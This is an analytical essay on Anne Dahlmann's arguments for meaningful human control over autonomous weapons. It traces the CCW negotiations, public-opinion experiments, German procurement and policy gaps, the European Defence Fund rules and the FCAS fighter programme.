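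In a release that Ziegler reposted, the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate. The previous mandate was for "elements of an instrument", and the new one is for the instrument itself. This is progress, but rather little for three years' work.

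It also means that states will miss the UN Secretary-General's deadline. In his 2023 New Agenda for Peace, he urged them to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, according to Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. The new mandate does not guarantee one even by 2028.

The major powers have different objections. In 2022, Russia called meaningful human control indispensable but opposed any extension of existing law. The United States preferred the term "human judgment". China supported regulation, but with a definition so narrow that the rules might barely restrict China. All three could therefore accept a general statement that humans matter, but probably not specific requirements for what humans must do.

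### With or without the major powers

Dahlmann and Dickow wanted the CCW to create the norm of human control and called for a timely compromise there. They wrote that a treaty made elsewhere could influence expectations but would initially have no legal effect on states outside it. Given which states oppose a treaty, such a treaty would mainly bind countries that are not building the most advanced weapons. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about General Assembly resolutions, which pass by majority vote but do not bind anyone. They thought regulation would be credible and lasting only with the support of all the major powers.

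The main argument for leaving the CCW is that consensus lets a single government delay the talks without penalty while its engineers keep developing the weapons. After twelve years, it is hard to blame the delay on the talks being new. According to Farge, some observers and former military officials now say that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. About 100 willing states could write stricter rules than 128 divided ones. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions both began outside the CCW, after talks within it had failed to reach consensus.

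Those precedents may not transfer well. A treaty can put pressure on outsiders if people can see when they do what it forbids. A photograph can show a landmine or an unexploded submunition, but the wreckage of a drone strike does not reveal whether an officer understood the target or had only two seconds to press a button. A norm of human control therefore depends more than a weapons ban does on users' willingness to disclose how they operate, which is a reason to want them inside the treaty.

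The answer also depends on which of Dahlmann's reasons for human control matters most. The risk of escalation falls only if rivals slow down together, so a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would do little to reduce it. But a state can protect accountability and human dignity regardless of what its opponents do, by requiring its own officers to make any decision to kill, and a treaty among willing states would at least hold them to that. Someone who cares mainly about dignity therefore has good reason to leave the CCW if the next two years of talks fail, and much more reason than someone worried about a crisis between nuclear powers.

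### What "public conscience" can add

Supporters of a treaty also appeal to the Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the clause, people affected by war remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. The preamble of the CCW refers to it. Lawyers disagree about its legal effect. Some argue that a weapon that revolts the public conscience may be unlawful even without a treaty, while others more cautiously see the clause as a guide to interpreting existing law and a reason to make new law.

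Campaigners have cited opinion polls as evidence of the public conscience. In 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow wrote that the polls' samples did not represent the world's population and that the questions were often leading, whether intentionally or not. They also doubted that a survey can capture the public conscience, because the answers partly reflect current media debates.

Seven years later, Dahlmann helped to run a more careful survey. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which she wrote with Rosendorf, Smetana and Marek Vranka, tested respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan before collecting the data. Earlier experiments had found that support depended on context, but nearly all had used American respondents, and many had described the target as a terrorist, which might have raised approval.

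The new experiment therefore varied the information respondents received about targeting risks, such as the weapon misidentifying its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. If average support differs between versions of a scenario, the change in wording is the likely cause.

People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, so the terrorist scenarios may have distorted the earlier results less than critics feared. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

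The response to risk matters for the Martens clause. If people judge these weapons partly by how likely they are to hit the wrong target, some of the opposition could fade as accuracy improves. But better accuracy would not address Dahlmann and Dickow's argument from dignity. The experiment provides no evidence that the public as a whole rejects the weapons on grounds of dignity, although average opinion can shift even when a large minority does not change its view.

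The experiment answers some of the 2019 criticism, because comparing randomly assigned versions shows how much the framing matters. But four countries still don't represent the world, and the higher support in China makes it awkward to speak of one public conscience. An experiment also cannot settle whether an opinion about an imagined attack is a moral conviction or a first reaction.

A larger survey is somewhat more favourable to campaigners. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI, ranging from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions explained little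 about attitudes to the other uses, and people who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more willing to accept it in the armed forces.

This pattern fits a rule about human control better than a general rejection of military AI, but it is weaker evidence for any particular standard of control. Someone who dislikes "fully autonomous lethal force" may be picturing a robot hunting people through a city, and might not object to a ship's gun shooting down a missile. A respondent who accepts a human in the loop has not said whether approving a list of targets with no time to check it would be enough.

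## What does she want Germany and the European Union to do?

Germany does not need other states' agreement in Geneva to decide how its own armed forces may use autonomous weapons. Its governments have promised for years to work for an international ban, but when Dahlmann and Dickow examined German policy in 2019, no national document defined the human control that such a ban would protect. In 2023, Dahlmann was still calling for a national document that did so.

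### The missing definition

In their 2013 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties promised to work towards a ban on fully automated weapons that exclude humans from the decision to use force. The 2018 agreement made a similar promise. Dahlmann and Dickow found very little policy behind these promises. The defence ministry's 2016 white paper did not mention military robotics, and the government had no working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The promise may also be weaker than it sounds, because the German word *Ächtung*, roughly "outlawing", does not have to mean a legally binding ban, as Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs noted in 2021.

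Dahlmann and Dickow wanted the foreign and defence ministries to draft a document together. It would define the weapons, set a political and legal framework for autonomous functions in the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), and keep military research within that framework. They thought the defence ministry had to develop the definition, because it might one day use such weapons and because the US Department of Defense had already written one. The Bundestag could then debate the draft and back its principles with a resolution.

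By 2021 the German delegation in Geneva had at least described what it meant by human control. It said the operator should know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two interact, and should be able to trust the weapon to act as intended. It did not consider constant physical control necessary. Dahlmann's standard requires both understanding and the ability to intervene, and the German description covers understanding better. German procurement officials also cannot work out what to order from a statement made to other diplomats.

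A ban on LAWS had found no majority in the Bundestag because several parliamentary groups complained that nobody had defined the term and did not want to restrict the technology too early. Dahlmann and her two co-authors saw a requirement of human control as a way around much of that problem, and they thought a consensus on it was emerging across the parties. They suggested that the next coalition agreement make human control a test for all future weapons development.

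That did not produce the detailed policy they were hoping for. In her 2023 statement, Dahlmann told the Bundestag subcommittee that national guidance still consisted essentially of two sentences in the coalition agreement. She compared this with three allies:

- **United States:** the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous functions in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The government also published a political declaration on the military use of AI.
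- **France:** an ethics committee appointed by the government published a comprehensive report on autonomous weapons.
- **Britain:** a House of Lords committee was examining AI in weapon systems, the second time the country had taken up the subject.

She did not necessarily agree with what these documents contained. She argued that a parliament and the public can respond to a published position, and that countries with one were shaping the Geneva debate. Her comparison concerns how clear the policies were rather than how restrictive, since the United States had the most developed policy of the three and also opposed binding rules. A German document could be equally permissive, but people could at least argue with it.

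### What companies settle in the meantime

Her more urgent warning in 2023 was that Germany was already taking part in arms projects with autonomous functions, while the state largely left it to companies to decide whether and how to design the human role in them. Engineers who lay out the operator's screen or choose the training data also determine what the operator can later notice and change. If the Bundeswehr writes its rules after the weapon is finished, the weapon may not allow operators to follow them.

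Dahlmann and Dickow had already described how dependent the armed forces were on manufacturers. The Bundeswehr leased its Heron reconnaissance drone, for example, and for safety reasons only the manufacturer's staff could launch and land it.

The debate about arming the successor, the Heron TP, made Dahlmann think further ahead. In her paper *Heron TP* (2020), she judged that putting missiles on the five leased drones would be fairly unproblematic in itself. Pilots would control them from a ground station in the area of operations, under rules meant to prevent emotional distance from the fighting. She also expected little military benefit. In DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020), she explained that such slow aircraft could help against insurgents, but that an enemy would quickly shoot them down in a war to defend Germany.

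Dahlmann was concerned that developers could move one function after another from the ground station to the drone, each time making it faster or less dependent on its data link. She did not expect the next drone, or the one after that, to be fully autonomous, but she expected many grey areas along the way. She therefore wanted the Bundestag to use the decision to draw a clear line. This is a good argument for setting limits early, but a much weaker one for refusing remotely controlled drones, which she did not ask parliament to do.

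The Social Democrats, the junior coalition partner, withheld their support that December, saying the Bundestag had not debated the issue enough. By 2023 Dahlmann was citing the drone debate as an example to avoid. She wanted a broad public discussion of autonomous weapons that did not take ten years and that the defence ministry did not dominate.

In a later policy brief, *Für eine gerechtere und friedlichere Welt*, Brauer and Dahlmann (2024) gave another reason to involve outsiders. They asked the government to apply its feminist foreign policy consistently to arms control, which for them includes asking whom a decision affects and who gets to make it. They warned that developers' unconscious prejudices can enter target recognition through the training data or the chosen indicators. In the American drone war in Afghanistan, they wrote, young men counted almost automatically as fighters.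 Software built on that assumption would repeat it, and an officer who saw only the label "combatant" might not know what it was based on.

Brauer and Dahlmann concluded that the government, as the customer, must bring in experts from politics, research and society as early as possible. Their Afghan example concerns human practice, so it shows where a bias could come from but doesn't show that any German system has one. It still fits the 2023 argument well. A buyer can ask for different training data before signing a contract, but has much less power to do so afterwards.

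### A European position

Dahlmann and Dickow thought a common position among EU member states could decisively influence the Geneva talks, especially if it proposed how to design human control. The European Parliament had called for such a position in September 2018, but its resolution did not bind the member states, and they disagreed. Austria wanted a comprehensive ban, Britain, then still a member, opposed regulation, and Germany and France sought a middle course.

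In 2017, Germany and France had proposed a political declaration that could set out principles such as human control and explain in more detail how states should put them into practice. Germany saw it as a first step towards a binding ban, while France had not yet shown that it was open to binding rules. Dahlmann and Dickow considered the proposal useful because it gave two governments with different aims a common basis that the rest of the EU could build on.

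They also saw a risk that negotiations would stop after this first step, because states that had signed a declaration could say they had dealt with the problem. National governments would meanwhile continue to make important decisions with worldwide effects. Dahlmann and Dickow therefore thought a declaration would need continued political pressure behind it.

In 2021, Dahlmann and her new co-authors assumed that the United States, Russia and probably China would not agree to binding rules. They saw three options for Germany. It could promote a treaty outside the CCW, but that would give up the chance to restrain an arms race among those powers. It could accept the deadlock. Or it could act as a mediator and try to keep the Geneva talks moving with non-binding documents and more detailed versions of the guiding principles. They preferred this third option, which relies on the kind of soft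 agreement that had worried Dahlmann and Dickow two years earlier. The change seems to reflect lower expectations of the major powers more than a new view of what the rules should contain.

They argued that accepting the deadlock was not sensible because the EU and NATO needed a common concept of human control whatever happened in Geneva. For instance, if American forces ran a highly automated operation that Germany considered unlawful or unethical, the allies could be unable to fight together. The EU was also already spending money under a rule that depended on the concept.

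### The European Defence Fund's exclusion clause

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development. An early draft of its rules explicitly excluded autonomous weapons. The version of November 2018 required only that funded work not lead to weapons that violate existing international law. In March 2019, negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on a compromise between the two, which excluded the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans.

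Dahlmann and Dickow welcomed this as a legal instrument that would define LAWS and make the technology ineligible for funding. They also wanted the EU to fund research on how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Two years later, Dahlmann and her co-authors pointed out that the fund required human control, but nobody had settled the criteria for checking whether a project provided it.

The wording makes proposals hard to check. A drone that needs its operator's confirmation in only one of its modes still offers the *possibility* of human control, so a lenient assessor could approve it. The reference to strikes against humans again raises the problem of crewed vehicles, since a developer could describe a weapon as anti-tank even though tanks have people inside. Assessors also see proposals years before anyone uses the weapons, so in Dahlmann's terms they can examine control by design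 but can only guess at control in use. Criteria could still help, for example by requiring applicants to specify how long an operator has to reject a target and what the screen shows.

### The Future Combat Air System

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was the largest test of whether European partners could agree on such things. Germany, France and Spain planned a crewed fighter jet that would fly with drones and share data through a "combat cloud". They wanted it in service by 2040. The cloud was supposed to give everyone on a mission the same picture of the situation, plan their actions and coordinate them in real time.

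In 2021, Dahlmann and her co-authors reported that the three countries had not yet agreed on requirements for the system's autonomous functions or limits on what it could do by itself. The cloud might, for example, assign a French drone to attack a target that a German sensor had found. If German rules required a person to confirm the target and French rules did not, the engineers would have to know which rule applied before writing the software. A general commitment by all three governments to human control would not settle that question.

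Dahlmann was a member of the expert panel that Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up in 2019 to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for FCAS. In FCAS Forum's *Experts panel*, she says her particular interests there are human-machine interaction and human control in the use of weapons. The attendance lists in FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* include her at five working meetings between October 2020 and March 2023, alongside Airbus managers, officers, ministry officials and other researchers. One session dealt with transferring the rules of humanitarian law into AI, which she and Dickow had considered difficult and perhaps impossible.

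She was also one of 18 people who signed FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, published in November 2020. The signatories wrote that a European system without a high level of automation would be ineffective and therefore pointless. The question for them was how an automated decision could remain a human one, and which role people had to keep. Airbus's head of FCAS and the general responsible for it at the defence ministry also signed, so the text is better evidence of what the signatories could agree on than of Dahlmann's own priorities.

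Two months earlier, she had written in her Heron paper that an industry-led panel was not enough and that parliament had to deal with these projects. That view is consistent with her membership of the panel, because a panel can tell engineers which questions to ask but has no authority to stop a project or withhold its money. Several members of the Bundestag were due to attend the March 2023 meeting as guests, but that falls well short of parliamentary scrutiny.

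The partners never had to settle their argument over human control. In June 2026, Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had given up on the jet, the core of a €100 billion project. Rinke described disputes over technical specifications and who would control the project, and very different requirements for the aircraft, but did not include human control of weapons among the reasons. The combat cloud, arguably the part for which an agreement on human control matters most, may survive under the FCAS name.

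An alliance of eight companies led by Airbus soon launched its own project, according to Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026). But Defence Minister Boris Pistorius has ruled out a purely German jet. He wants to choose between two options by the end of March 2027, according to Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026). Germany could join GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese programme, whose jet should enter service in 2035. Or it could start a new European project with Spain and possibly Sweden, which would not deliver until the early 2040s.

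Either route means negotiating the human role with new partners, though GCAP might leave Germany with little to negotiate. The *Financial Times* reported that Italy's defence minister wanted to offer Germany only observer status, which would give it no part in designing the aircraft. Italy denied this and called observer status a first step to full membership. If Germany joined as an observer, others would make the design decisions that Dahlmann wants the German state to make early.

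### German policy in 2026

Germany's public position has meanwhile become more permissive. In September, Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*, for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, that the government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement and is pressing for more leeway internationally. The first position need not contradict Dahlmann's standard, which the air defence gun MANTIS can meet even in automatic mode, but that depends on which weapons the government has in mind and where it would use them. Pressing for more leeway is harder to reconcile with her advice that Germany use its influence to strengthen the norm.

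The question matters for procurement. Eckert reports that the German company Helsing, which offers autonomous drones and aircraft, already supplies the Bundeswehr. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, writes that the Bundeswehr wants to use weapons with autonomous capabilities in future. In a contract for an attack drone, the defence ministry could require that the operator be able to see why the software classified something as a target, or that the drone break off its attack if the operator does not respond. If the ministry has no settled view on such details, it may end up adopting the supplier's defaults as German policy.

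There has been some progress on the missing definition. In November 2026, parliamentary researchers completed the Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) for a member who had asked when human involvement in a decision to use force amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. Their criteria, which include understanding the system, predictability, monitoring and effective ways to intervene, are close to what Dahlmann and iPRAW proposed. The researchers also devote a section to defence ministry guidelines, so officials now have more than a coalition agreement to work from. To meet Dahlmann's demands, such guidelines would have to be open to public debate and act as a red line for arms projects.

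Marxsen still thinks that the concept of human control needs a more precise definition and that Germany should push hard for international regulation. Dahlmann and Dickow's study and *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), an essay in the political monthly *Blätter*, both criticize how little people discuss the ethical and legal questions that military AI raises.

### Fighting at machine speed

Many officers would object that Germany would put itself in danger by waiting for a human to approve each attack. An office responsible for developing the German army raised this problem in a working paper that used the English phrases "fight at machine speed" and "deploy at machine speed". If an attacker's systems find a target and fire within seconds, a defender that needs an officer's approval may lose its weapons before the officer has read the screen. An enemy who knows this may also be less afraid to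 attack, so a rule meant to prevent unlawful killing could weaken deterrence.

Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs took seriously the concern that human control could slow a defender down. They asked the Bundeswehr for a clear position on it, including what a duty of human control would mean for defending Germany and its allies. They also insisted that legal and ethical limits would still apply, and pointed to the possibilities of arms control. Dahlmann and Dickow had argued earlier that more was at stake than military advantage, because people could partly lose control over a conflict fought by machines. Neither reply explains how a slower defender would withstand a faster attacker.

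Speed matters most when a missile is already on its way, and Dahlmann accepts automatic interception in suitable surroundings. A strike on a vehicle parked in a village rarely has to happen within two seconds, and waiting can reveal that the people beside it are civilians. Under her standard, Germany could therefore automate much of its air defence and still require a person to decide on most attacks on ground targets.

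Jamming is harder to deal with. An attack drone that loses its data link cannot receive human confirmation, and Dahlmann noted in 2020 that autonomous functions make a drone less vulnerable to interference. The Bundestag's researchers treat lost links and swarms as special cases. A German rule could require the drone to abort, but then an enemy with a good jammer could defeat it by jamming alone. Or the rule could let the drone continue within limits a commander had approved beforehand, which is the "boxed autonomy" iPRAW warned about.
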